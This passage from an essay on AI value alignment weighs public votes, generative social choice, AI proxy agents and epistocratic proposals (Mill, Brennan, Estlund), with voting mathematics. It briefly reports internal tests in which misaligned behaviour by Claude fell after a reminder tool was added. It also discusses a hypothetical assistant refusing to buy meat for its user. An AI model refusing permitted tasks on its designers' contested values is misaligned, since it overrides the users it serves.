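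The number of voters has little effect on how many options a vote offers. Polling ten times as many people from the same population would not change a statement's expected GAC score, but having more groups would lower it. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.66 with four.

### Generating the options from what people write

Fish and colleagues tried to avoid both fixed ballots and the search for a single consensus. They asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy and used the language model GPT-4o to turn their answers into five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. The method, which they call generative social choice, works in rounds:

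1. GPT-4o writes several candidate statements, each based on the views of a cluster of similar participants.
2. It predicts how every remaining participant would rate each candidate on a seven-point scale.
3. The process keeps the candidate whose twentieth-highest predicted rating is greatest, so that 20 people like it as much as possible.
4. It assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, removes them and starts again with the rest.

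With perfect predictions and perfectly chosen candidates, the final list would be mathematically guaranteed to leave no group of 20 or more people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below it. The actual predictions were off by 0.93 points on average.

To test the list, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 new participants and assigned 20 to each statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is impressive for a list of five, but the matching helped, and a list of five statements from one ordinary request to GPT-4o reached 78. Three of the five statements favoured abortion rights, one opposed them and one was in between, so the process didn't have to hide the disagreement.

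A language model can process only so much text at once, so it may not be able to consider the views of a whole country together. Fish and colleagues prove that if preferences could take any form, working from limited groups of participants might require an exponentially growing number of requests. But if preferences have some structure, for example because they vary along a few dimensions, a random sample of participants is enough to write the statements. The sample size needed depends on the number of statements and the complexity of the preferences, not on the size of the population.

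In that case, a larger electorate neither reduces nor adds detail, because the list still has five statements. With five statements, a group has a guaranteed claim only if it makes up at least a fifth of the participants. The 60 people with first-hand experience in the earlier example of 1,000 would have one only if the list had at least 17 statements and they all wanted the same statement.

In a follow-up study, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If the limit is 100 words, a group of 6 per cent has a claim to six of them. Software can write as many options as anyone wants, but the researchers note that longer lists are harder to read, even though they can represent more nuanced positions.

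### AI agents standing in for participants

Two projects from 2026 try to get around limited attention by having AI agents take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, and propose and rank group statements. In principle, this lets each person contribute to far more questions than they have time for.

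The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that agents partly fill gaps in their information about users with the model's own tendencies. If so, adding agents would increase the number of ballots but provide little new information.

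The problem of vagueness also came back. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and none was best at both representing the agents' opinions and producing a statement specific enough to base a policy on.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents drafted free-text policies for simulated people. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To get real disagreement, the researchers switched the task to dividing a budget among four priorities they had written themselves.

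They then tested this version with 746 Americans. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 when they took part in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. But all the other members of each participant's group were AI agents speaking for invented people, so the experiment measured how people feel about being represented but didn't test whether thousands of them can write a detailed policy together.

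Equal participation didn't guarantee equal influence either. In a separate experiment, simulated people instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative pulled the result closer to their side.

Participants could divide the budget among the four fixed priorities in any proportions. Similarly, there are 24 ways to rank OpenAI's four replies. A vote with few options can therefore still collect detailed answers.

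### Which limits can change

Better tools have loosened some of these limits. Organisers no longer have to write every option in advance or show every voter the same questions. Language models can read more answers than any research team, but they may miss or oversimplify what people meant. The footnote is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it is a fair description of votes held with older tools.

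Other limits are arithmetic. One person can judge only so many statements, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of statements. With three or more options, majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A list short enough to read in a few minutes has little room for the views of a 6 per cent minority. Adding voters eases the shortage of judgments and does not worsen the other limits if the number of statements stays the same. Vague wording belongs to neither kind of limit because it comes largely from a decision to look for statements that every group will accept, and organisers can change that decision.

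## The case for choosing experts or giving them more votes

Longer ballots and better software let the 60 people with first-hand experience say more, but they still hold only 6 per cent of the votes. The direct remedy is to give people who know more a larger say. Its defenders argue that a vote gives power over other people as well as oneself. Nobody, they say, has a basic right to run other people's lives, so anyone who wants a share of that power should be fit to use it.

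### Mill's plural voting

When John Stuart Mill wrote about electoral reform, most British adults could not vote. He wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class, but he also wanted educated people to have several votes each. Mill's *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) suggests roughly this scale:

| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman | 3 |
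| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, doctor, clergyman, artist or other professional | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate | At least as many as a professional |

Mill used occupation as a rough test of education because Britain had no national examinations that could measure it directly. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he added that people should have practised an occupation for about three years before it earned them extra votes, so that they wouldn't take one up just for the votes.

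In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner (2024) finds three arguments in Mill's writings for giving better-educated people more votes. The first is that manual workers would be a majority under universal suffrage and might pass laws that served only their own class. The second is that better-educated people are more likely to be right about what is good for everyone. The third is that citizens learn from how a constitution distributes votes, and equal votes would lead them to believe that knowledge deserves no more influence than ignorance.

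Mill compares politics to a business owned by two people. If they disagree, one of them has to give way, and Mill thinks it is worse if that is the one with better judgment. He admits that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but believes we can roughly compare large groups.

Mill also set limits on extra votes. He thought wealth should not earn them, because it depends too much on luck, although he would have let some property owners keep their existing double votes until a better test existed. In his view, educated people should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else combined, since they could then pass selfish laws. He wanted them to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". He also insisted that even the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

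In principle, Mill would have let everyone keep at least one vote. He thought that people rightly feel insulted when they have no say at all, but that only a fool minds when someone who understands a subject better has more say. Turner explains the difference by distinguishing two purposes of voting. People vote to tell the government what their interests are, which takes no special competence, and to help decide what is good for everyone, which does. But Mill would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, people who paid no tax, and people who could not support themselves.

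Many interpreters have read Mill's plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the move to universal suffrage. Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues that Mill meant it to last indefinitely. But Turner points out that Mill conceded in his *Autobiography* that good education for everyone might make it unnecessary.

Giving informed voters a few extra votes can make the result much more likely to be right. In the earlier example of 60 informed voters and 940 others who were right 45 per cent of the time, the majority was right about 13 per cent of the time. If each of the 60 had two votes, the result would be right about 79 per cent of the time. With three votes each, it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, even though the 60 would hold 16 per cent of all votes. Mill's limit would allow them up to 15 votes each,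 because with 16 they would outvote everyone else.

But Mill's scale would not give the extra votes to these 60 people. It would give a lawyer who had never faced an abortion decision five or six votes on how the assistant should reply, and an unskilled labourer who had faced one a single vote. General education is a poor guide to who understands a particular situation, so the organisers would need a separate test for each question.

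### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a political system that distributes power by knowledge or competence. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) begins with criminal trials. Brennan imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts would bind the defendant, even if it happened to be correct, and that the good work of most other juries would not change this.

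Brennan derives from this what he calls the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Governments make decisions with these effects all the time, and voters choose the governments. He concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury.

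The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing more than other people does not make anyone their boss. Brennan replies that he needs to show only that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, not that experts have a right to rule. This weaker claim is easier to defend because he has to identify only the people who know too little, not those who know the most.

In 2011 Brennan proposed using an exam on basic social science and the candidates to exclude incompetent voters, much as a driving test excludes incompetent drivers. He accepts for the sake of argument that this would be unjust, since reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. But he argues that voting ages have the same fault, because they exclude some 17-year-olds who would vote well and admit many adults who vote badly, and few people consider this a terrible wrong. He concludes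 that a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, but some people would never pass the exam. Brennan, however, expects that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. A jury settles a question of fact, while voters also choose their government's aims, and an economics exam cannot show whose aims are better.

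The jury comparison also assumes that each voter must be competent, but random errors can cancel out in a large group. Brennan answers that real voters' errors do not cancel out, and cites Caplan and Althaus.

In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) considers this the most compelling argument for epistocracy but thinks nobody could put it into practice. Brennan's own examples of incompetent voters include people who choose a candidate out of racism, and they could pass a test of economics and current affairs. Competent voters must therefore also want to do what is right. No exam can test for this motive, because people can lie about it. This matters even more in a vote on values than in an ordinary election. Someone could know a great deal about pregnancy and counselling and still want the assistant to manipulate the woman who asks for help.

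Brennan himself worries that a governing party would write the exam to exclude its opponents. The countries that most need an exam may also be the least able to run one honestly. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run one, but thinks Italy needs it more. He therefore suggests starting with one American state, such as New Hampshire, and admits that nobody knows how well the exam would work.

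### From exams to lotteries

Some proposals would give more competent citizens greater influence without taking votes away from anyone. In a 2016 Los Angeles Times article, Brennan described a form of epistocracy in which voting power remains widespread but the votes of more knowledgeable citizens count more, as in Mill's scheme. Kogelmann describes a proposed council, open to anyone who passes a test, that could veto laws but not make them.

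A third proposal, the simulated oracle, is meant to estimate how the whole public would vote if it were well informed. Everyone votes, answers questions about their background and takes a short test of political knowledge. Within each demographic group, the votes of people who did well on the test then replace the votes of those who did badly. With an exam, the people who pass may come mostly from certain groups, and replacing votes within each group reduces this problem.

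For example, suppose 1,000 voters belong to two groups of 500. In one group, 100 people pass the test and 60 of them support option A. In the other, 20 pass and 6 of them support A. If only the people who passed could vote, A would win by 66 votes to 54. The simulated oracle scales the votes of those who passed in each group up to the group's full size, so A gets 300 votes from the first group and 150 from the second, and loses by 450 to 550.

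The method assumes that the other 480 people in the second group would agree with the 20 who passed if they knew as much. Those 20 may differ from the rest in ways that no survey recorded, as Arthur Lupia's criticism of political quizzes suggests. Each of them also counts as 25 people, so A would win if three of them switched to it.

The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra proposes an enfranchisement lottery, which requires no test of knowledge. A random draw excludes most citizens from a given election. The rest learn about the options, for instance by questioning experts and deliberating in small groups, and then vote. López-Guerra (2021) points out in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* that the draw produces a small copy of the whole electorate, so any difference in the result should come from what its members learn. The lottery also treats nobody as unable to understand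 politics, because everyone has the same chance of selection and is initially presumed to know too little.

Brennan doubts that a few days are enough, since most students still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. López-Guerra replies that voters need to know only whether experts expect a policy to work, not why it would, just as parents can make a good decision about brain surgery for their child after consulting several neurologists. He suggests having 50 randomly chosen economics professors score each candidate's economic proposals and letting the voters read the scores.

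This works for questions about consequences, but a panel of economists could not tell the voters which consequences to prefer. The lottery also helps a small group with unusual experience less than extra votes would, because the 60 would still make up only about 6 per cent of a random sample.

López-Guerra accepts that whoever designs the lessons could slant them, but notes that whoever writes an exam could do the same. In 2021 he argued only that no other way of allocating votes is clearly better than the lottery. Ten years earlier, in *The enfranchisement lottery*, he had judged universal suffrage better on balance, because people are more likely to see its elections as fair, which helps keep a country stable.

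### How much weight an expert should have

None of these designs settles how many extra votes an expert should have. The best answer comes from two papers that extend the mathematics behind Condorcet's jury theorem to people of unequal competence: Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. If a person picks the better of two options with probability p, their vote should have the weight

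w = log(p / (1 − p)).

To see why, suppose a group has voted on options A and B. If A is the better option, everyone who chose A was right and everyone who chose B was wrong. Because the votes are independent, the probability of this pattern of votes is the product of p for each A voter and 1 − p for each B voter. If B is better, the probability is the product of 1 − p for each A voter and p for each B voter. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

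(product of p / (1 − p) over the A voters) / (product of p / (1 − p) over the B voters).

If both options were equally likely to be better before the vote, A is now more likely to be better whenever this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should choose A whenever the weights of the A voters add up to more than those of the B voters. No other rule is right more often, because for every pattern of votes this one picks the option that is more likely to be better.

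Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, since their vote carries no information. Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the group should count their vote for the other side. Each person's weight depends only on their own competence, not on who else is in the group.

In a group of five, one expert might be right 90 per cent of the time and the other four each right 60 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the expert decides the outcome even if they all disagree, and the group is right 90 per cent of the time.

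With equal votes, the correct side needs three of the five. If the expert is right, at least two of the others must be right as well, which happens 82 per cent of the time. If the expert is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 48 per cent of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.79.

A weighted vote can be more accurate than a single expert. Shapley and Grofman consider a group with two experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time and three other members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. An equal vote would be right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either expert alone, but the best weighted vote would be right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under this rule, the experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

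A small change in one member's competence can also change which rule is best. In a group of three with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the most competent member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves from 0.55 to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- There are exactly two options, and one of them is better.
- Before the vote, each option is equally likely to be the better one.
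- Choosing A wrongly is as bad as choosing B wrongly.
- The members judge independently of each other.
- They all want the same thing and differ only in how well they can tell which option would achieve it.
- Somebody knows how competent each member is.

Experts' judgments often violate the independence assumption because experts have read the same books and learned from the same teachers. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgments are correlated as a bloc, with a weight that reflects how often the bloc is right. Ten experts who always agree and are right 90 per cent of the time should have a combined weight of 2.20, the same as one such expert.

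The assumption that participants share a goal is harder to meet for questions about values. If some participants think the assistant should protect the woman's freedom to choose and others think it should protect her faith, they have different goals, not just different levels of skill at finding the same answer. The formula could still help with a narrower question, such as which of two replies would leave her feeling less pressured.

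### When the credential is wrong

Organisers rarely know anyone's competence, so in practice they rely on credentials such as a degree or a profession. Suppose each member of the group of five is right 60 per cent of the time, but the group lets one member decide because of a credential. Its decisions will then be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent if all five had equal votes.

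Let q be the probability that the credential is right, meaning that its holder really has a competence of 0.9 and not 0.6. Deferring to the holder beats equal votes if

0.90q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.786q + 0.683(1 − q),

which is true when q is above about 0.42. The credential can therefore be wrong more often than it is right and still be worth following. This favours the case for experts, although it assumes that a person with a false credential is no worse than anyone else.

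A compromise often does better than either extreme. Suppose the person with the credential has three votes and the others have one each, so that the holder wins with the support of any one other member:

| Rule | Credential right | Credential wrong | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Three votes for the holder | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The holder decides | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

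Of these rules, equal votes are best if the credential identifies a real expert less than about 31 per cent of the time, and letting the holder decide is best if it does so more than about 78 per cent of the time. Between those rates, giving the holder three votes is best, because it captures most of the benefit of a real expert and still lets the other four voters overrule a false one. This supports Mill's preference for limited extra votes over handing the decision to experts.

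The danger is greater when a credential selects many people who share the same mistake. Suppose all 60 chosen people in the group of 1,000 are wrong and the other 940 are each right 55 per cent of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right about 86 per cent of the time. Giving each of the 60 three votes reduces that to about 0.2 per cent, whereas the same extra votes almost guaranteed the right answer when the 60 were well informed.

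Even when a credential perfectly identifies the most competent person, leaving the decision to that person is not always justified. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, consider groups whose members' competence follows a particular bell curve. When average competence is below 0.55, a majority vote in a group of up to 35 people is more likely to be right than the group's best member. When the average is between 0.59 and 0.77, this holds only for groups of up to about 11.

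When later events show who was right, organisers can judge expertise by track record instead of credentials. Forecasters build a track record quickly, but it is much less clear what would count as a correct past judgment about values.

### Chosen experts in work on AI values

AI researchers and companies already consult chosen experts about values, usually without giving anyone a vote. In a method by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, a person or an AI system judges a new case by comparing it with similar ones that a community has already decided, much as a court follows precedents. In a related project, Chen, Zhang and other researchers asked experts in a field (lawyers, for questions about legal advice) to identify the features of a case that should affect the answer.

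Experts who judge specific cases are less likely to end up with the vague principles that broad agreement tends to produce. But the choice of experts affects which features of a case anyone considers. A panel of doctors and ethicists might list the woman's age, her health and the law where she lives. Someone who had faced the same decision might add whether she has told anyone, and whether that person is pressing her to decide. The project by Chen, Zhang and their colleagues planned to have members of the public judge and improve the cases too, so choosing experts for one step need not exclude everyone else from the rest.

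In 2025, Erich Riesen and Mark Boespflug proposed anchoring AI in moral expertise. The proposal is appealing if some people judge moral questions better than others, which many philosophers dispute. Millions of people may follow an AI system's advice, and few would want that advice to repeat a popular prejudice. But developers would still have to decide who the moral experts are, as Gabriel pointed out, and what to do when they disagree.

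Anthropic asked experts from different fields and traditions for feedback while writing the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its AI model, Claude. During 2026 it expanded these exchanges into a series of dialogues. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the first round included scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

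At least one conversation led to an experiment. After scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can help people keep to their values under pressure, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests when the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, but they do not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use it.

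Here the experts contributed an idea that a ballot with prepared options would probably have missed, and Anthropic could test it without first settling which tradition is right about morality. But Anthropic only consults these experts and makes the decisions itself. It chooses whom to invite, and it says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training. The clergy and scholars have no votes, weighted or equal, and Anthropic can ignore their advice even when they all agree.

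## The case for equal influence

If organisers could identify the experts, giving them extra votes would often make decisions more accurate. Some philosophers think extra votes would still be wrong, because they rank people who should be treated as equals. Others think the plan fails to improve accuracy, because the people it selects may judge worse than the public as a whole.

### Equal standing

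The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny both base the case for democracy on the relations between citizens. Christiano argues that people see the world from their own position and easily misjudge what is good for others, so they will always disagree about which laws treat everyone fairly. Laws that only some citizens consider fair are therefore not enough to show all of them that they count equally. Everyone can see whether votes are equal, and a person with fewer votes than her neighbour has reason to think that her interests count for less.

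Kolodny is concerned about subordination. People who must live under decisions that others have more opportunity to influence rank below those others in an important respect, however wise the decisions are. When everyone has the same opportunity, no one ranks above the losing side in this respect.

In the example of the AI assistant and the woman considering an abortion, one of the 940 people without first-hand experience could agree that the other 60 know more and still object to giving them three votes each. But this objection is weaker than the objection to Mill's scale, which gives the same people extra votes on every question. If the extra votes went to different people on each question, based on their experience, no lasting hierarchy would form.

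Equal standing doesn't explain why people should vote at all. Estlund (2008) points out in *Democratic Authority* that tossing a coin is also fair. It gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and it would save the cost of campaigns and elections. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so Estlund infers that part of democracy's value comes from producing better decisions than a coin would. Brennan makes a similar argument against equal voting itself in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, where he argues that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to universal equal suffrage.

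Another argument for equal influence applies even to a ruler that never makes mistakes. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue accepts that the common objections to rule by experts may not apply to rule by AI. He objects that such a system would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. If an AI system abolished an unjust law, the citizens would have a better law but could not take credit for it.

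### From expert to boss

Estlund's own argument against rule by experts grants them nearly everything. He breaks the case for such rule into three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone made them.
2. A fairly small number of people know these standards better than everyone else.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over others.

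Estlund accepts the first premise because denying it would imply that civil rights campaigns rest on a confusion. Campaigners think that discrimination is unjust whatever the voters decide, which requires standards independent of the vote. He also accepts the second premise, because education and upbringing affect how well people judge, and people can owe each other equal respect without being equally wise.

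Estlund calls the third premise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argued this point against Bryan Caplan, who thinks economists know best about economic policy. If whoever is right may rule, then whether Catholics may rule everyone else depends only on whether Catholicism is true. Few non-Catholics would accept this, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

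Under Estlund's acceptability requirement, nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A qualified point of view need not be correct. The requirement excludes objections from people who are, for example, crazy or vicious, such as racists who claim a right to rule other races, but many objections based on sincere mistakes still count. An atheist's objection to laws based on Catholic doctrine would count even if the pope knew God's will.

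Estlund adds that whichever group is proposed as wiser, someone with a qualified point of view will deny that it is. So even real superior wisdom cannot justify giving a group power over everyone else.

In the abortion example, a priest, a doctor and a woman who regrets her abortion could all be reasonable and still disagree about who has the most insight into such decisions. Each would reject a panel that the others considered expert.

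But reasonable people also disagree about whether majority rule produces good decisions, so the requirement might seem to rule out democracy too. Estlund replies that unequal voting has more to justify. Under majority rule, the majority on each question rules the minority. Unequal voting also formally and permanently ranks some people above others, and if nobody can justify that ranking, the default is to leave it out.

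The reply is less convincing for people who lose every time. If the 940 always vote together, the 60 will lose every vote on abortion advice for as long as the rules last, and the same people will keep ruling them even though their ballots are formally equal.

Other philosophers doubt that the requirement does what Estlund wants. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that it does not rule out plural voting. Mill's version of plural voting limits the extra votes, which makes it harder to describe as one group ruling another. Thomas Mulligan argued in 2015 that Estlund makes objections so easy that probably no political arrangement, including democracy, could survive them. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement but considers it less unjust than universal suffrage.

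Estlund deliberately leaves open which points of view are qualified. He assumes, without arguing for it, that reasonable people can reject any proposed ruler's claim to special wisdom. A critic who thinks that only well-informed objections should count can therefore accept his requirement that political authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and still favour extra votes for experts.

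In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues against rule by experts without relying on an acceptability requirement. He claims that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's shortcomings, such as unreliable judgment. It fails as a remedy if people face very similar problems when they adopt a policy of obeying the expert. For instance, if the 940 cannot tell good advice about abortion from bad, they may be no better at telling good advisers from bad. An advantage of this argument is that nobody has to decide whose objections count. It is weaker where people can check expertise without sharing it, as when a forecaster has a long public record.

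### The demographic objection

Estlund also raises the demographic objection to epistocracy, which is that extra votes for educated people might not improve decisions. He accepts that a better-educated population would govern more wisely. But the educated part of a population might not govern more wisely than the whole, because its members may share other traits that do more harm than their education does good.

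Literacy tests in the American South are his main historical example. Literacy helps voters, but the tests kept many poor Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them. It is reasonable to think the tests left the electorate less able to recognise injustice, because they excluded the people who suffered from it most.

A good test can select a worse electorate. Suppose that 1,000 people vote on whether closing a bus route would cost many workers their jobs, and the correct answer is yes. Half of them drive to work and half take the bus. The organisers consider requiring voters to pass an economics test, and knowing enough to pass makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. But bus users know much more about who depends on the route, and drivers are more likely to have studied economics.

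| Group | Number of people | Chance of being right | Expected correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who pass | 400 | 40 per cent | 160 |
| Drivers who fail | 100 | 30 per cent | 30 |
| Bus users who pass | 100 | 75 per cent | 75 |
| Bus users who fail | 400 | 65 per cent | 260 |

If everyone votes, the correct answer gets about 525 of 1,000 votes and wins. If only those who pass the test can vote, it gets about 235 of 500 and loses. Overall, 58 per cent of those who fail are right, compared with 47 per cent of those who pass, even though within each of the two groups, those who pass tend to have better judgment.

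The organisers could correct for this in the same way as the simulated oracle, by scaling up the votes of the bus users who passed. The correct answer would then get 57.5 per cent, more than in the equal vote. But they can do so only if they know that taking the bus matters. If they balanced the voters by race, class and gender, and bus use was unrelated to these, the correct answer would still get 47 per cent.

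Estlund expects this problem to persist however many traits the organisers correct for. Some harmful traits are hard to measure, such as hidden racism, and there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. He thinks it is reasonable to suspect that educated people might have such traits, though he does not claim to know that they do, because privileged groups have so often wrongly claimed to be wiser. Under his requirement, a reasonable suspicion is enough.

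Mulligan's complaint is strongest here, since almost any institution might have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Ingham and Wiens avoid much of the difficulty in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* by generalising the objection into a problem of statistical inference that doesn't depend on whose doubts count as reasonable.

They point out that statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Similarly, knowledge can make each voter more likely to be right even if knowledgeable voters are no more likely to be right than others. Whatever led them to acquire the knowledge may also have given them traits that make them more likely to vote wrongly, a problem social scientists call selection bias.

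One source of selection bias is unequal opportunity, since university affects whom people meet and which news they trust as well as what they know. Another is people's motives for learning about politics. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people who study the candidates anyway may do it because they enjoy confirming their opinions or winning arguments. An exam on the candidates' positions would then select committed partisans, who tend to read the evidence in a biased way. A test about abortion might similarly favour campaigners on both sides over women who had quietly made the decision themselves.

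Brennan answers the demographic objection by saying that most people do not vote selfishly, so an electorate with too many advantaged people would not simply serve itself. But selection bias can distort the result even when nobody votes selfishly. The drivers in the example may care a great deal about bus users and still be wrong about what would happen to them.

Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody has given a good reason to expect the average voter who passes a test to be right more often than the average citizen. They do not claim that universal suffrage works better. Checking whether test-passers are right more often would require knowing which political options were best, which is usually the matter in dispute. Ingham and Wiens also compare only individual voters, leaving aside how votes combine in a group. Where later events do reveal the right answer, organisers could compare test-passers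 with citizens in general directly, and the objection would be much weaker.

### Where the objection applies to democracy

Selection bias can affect any group that gains power. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan accepts that political knowledge is unequal, with richer people, white people and men scoring higher on average in American surveys. But turnout in democracies is skewed too, so voters are not a fair sample of the public either. Unlike someone barred for failing an exam, a citizen who stays at home could have voted. This difference matters for fairness, but it doesn't make the result more accurate.

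In a 2025 paper, *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Adam Gibbons took the argument further. People living in an epistocracy could object to a proposal for universal suffrage on the grounds that the new voters might have traits that made their decisions worse. The same doubt applies to reforms within democracies. Some philosophers would give young people more weight in decisions about the distant future because they have more at stake, but young people may be less mature. Gibbons notes that democracies already have institutions that favour competence, including independent central banks and minimum voting ages. He cites evidence that independent central banks achieve lower inflation than those under closer political control.

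Defenders of democracy can reply that it has a long and fairly good record, while nobody has tried a voter exam like the one Brennan proposes. Gibbons answers that a good general record does not show that a particular reform that gives power to a particular group will improve decisions. The objection then becomes that whoever wants to change the current system must provide evidence.

Companies currently decide how their AI assistants behave, so a public vote and an expert panel would both be changes, and neither starts with an advantage. Supporters of equal voting therefore cannot appeal to experience to make it the default for setting AI values. They would need a moral reason, like the one Estlund gives for treating equality as the starting point.

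Estlund calls equal voting a questionable ideal rather than defending it, and gives examples of unequal power that he might accept, such as the extra power of legislators, judges, or voters in small American states. His argument also counts against treating any group's special insight as a reason for equal votes. Rural voters may understand rural life better than others do, but they may also be too attached to tradition. He applies the same doubt, with some hesitation, to the idea that victims of injustice understand justice best. It would also apply to the 60 people with first-hand experience. People who tell a chatbot about an abortion may differ from those who keep it to themselves, and living through the decision may distort people's judgment as well as inform it.

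Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and defend representative democracy as a special form of epistocracy. They argue that representative democracy cannot prevent some citizens from ruling others, but that a well-designed version can produce especially competent lawmakers, because elections can select capable people and holding office can make them decide more carefully. A legislator has a real chance of affecting the result and has to answer for it, so she has more reason to study a bill than an ordinary voter does.

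This avoids much of Estlund's argument because nobody has to agree on a test of wisdom. Citizens with equal votes choose who gets the extra power, and they can take it away. In the abortion example, the 1,000 participants could elect twelve people to write the guidance. They might choose several of the 60, or they might choose twelve confident speakers with no experience of the question. Elections help only if voters recognise competence, or if people become competent enough by holding office.

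### Whether an AI system can coerce its users

When political philosophers argue for democracy, they mostly have the state in mind, which can put people in prison. An AI assistant that gives bad advice has much less power. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum examine whether the philosophers' arguments also apply to AI. They think an AI system's values raise a question of coercion more often than one of authority. For example, a self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed prevents its passenger from going faster rather than ordering them to slow down.

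According to Steingrüber and Baum, anyone who prefers democratic methods to expert ones for this reason has to show four things:

1. The values built into an AI system can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Expert methods could not prevent or justify it.

On the first point, their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If it coerces anyone, the people who chose its values are responsible and the assistant is their tool, just as a bank account can be an abusive partner's tool for controlling someone. But a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop herself, is free to buy meat. Similarly, a supermarket that sells only vegan food does not coerce its customers if they can shop elsewhere. The refusal becomes coercive if the assistant is the only practical way to shop, or if the law requires people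 to use it.

The second point depends on moral uncertainty. The designers could justify the refusal if they could prove that eating meat is wrong, but nobody can settle such questions, so they have no justification. A defender of democracy who stresses this uncertainty must still be fairly sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum think this is possible, since people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others.

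The third point has two problems. A democratic process needs rules, such as who may vote and how to count the votes, and some people will reasonably reject those rules. The process cannot justify them without relying on them. Also, the values that everyone can agree on may be too vague to guide a system. Broad agreement made the public constitution from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project vague in this way. If developers then fill the gaps themselves, their choices may coerce users after all.

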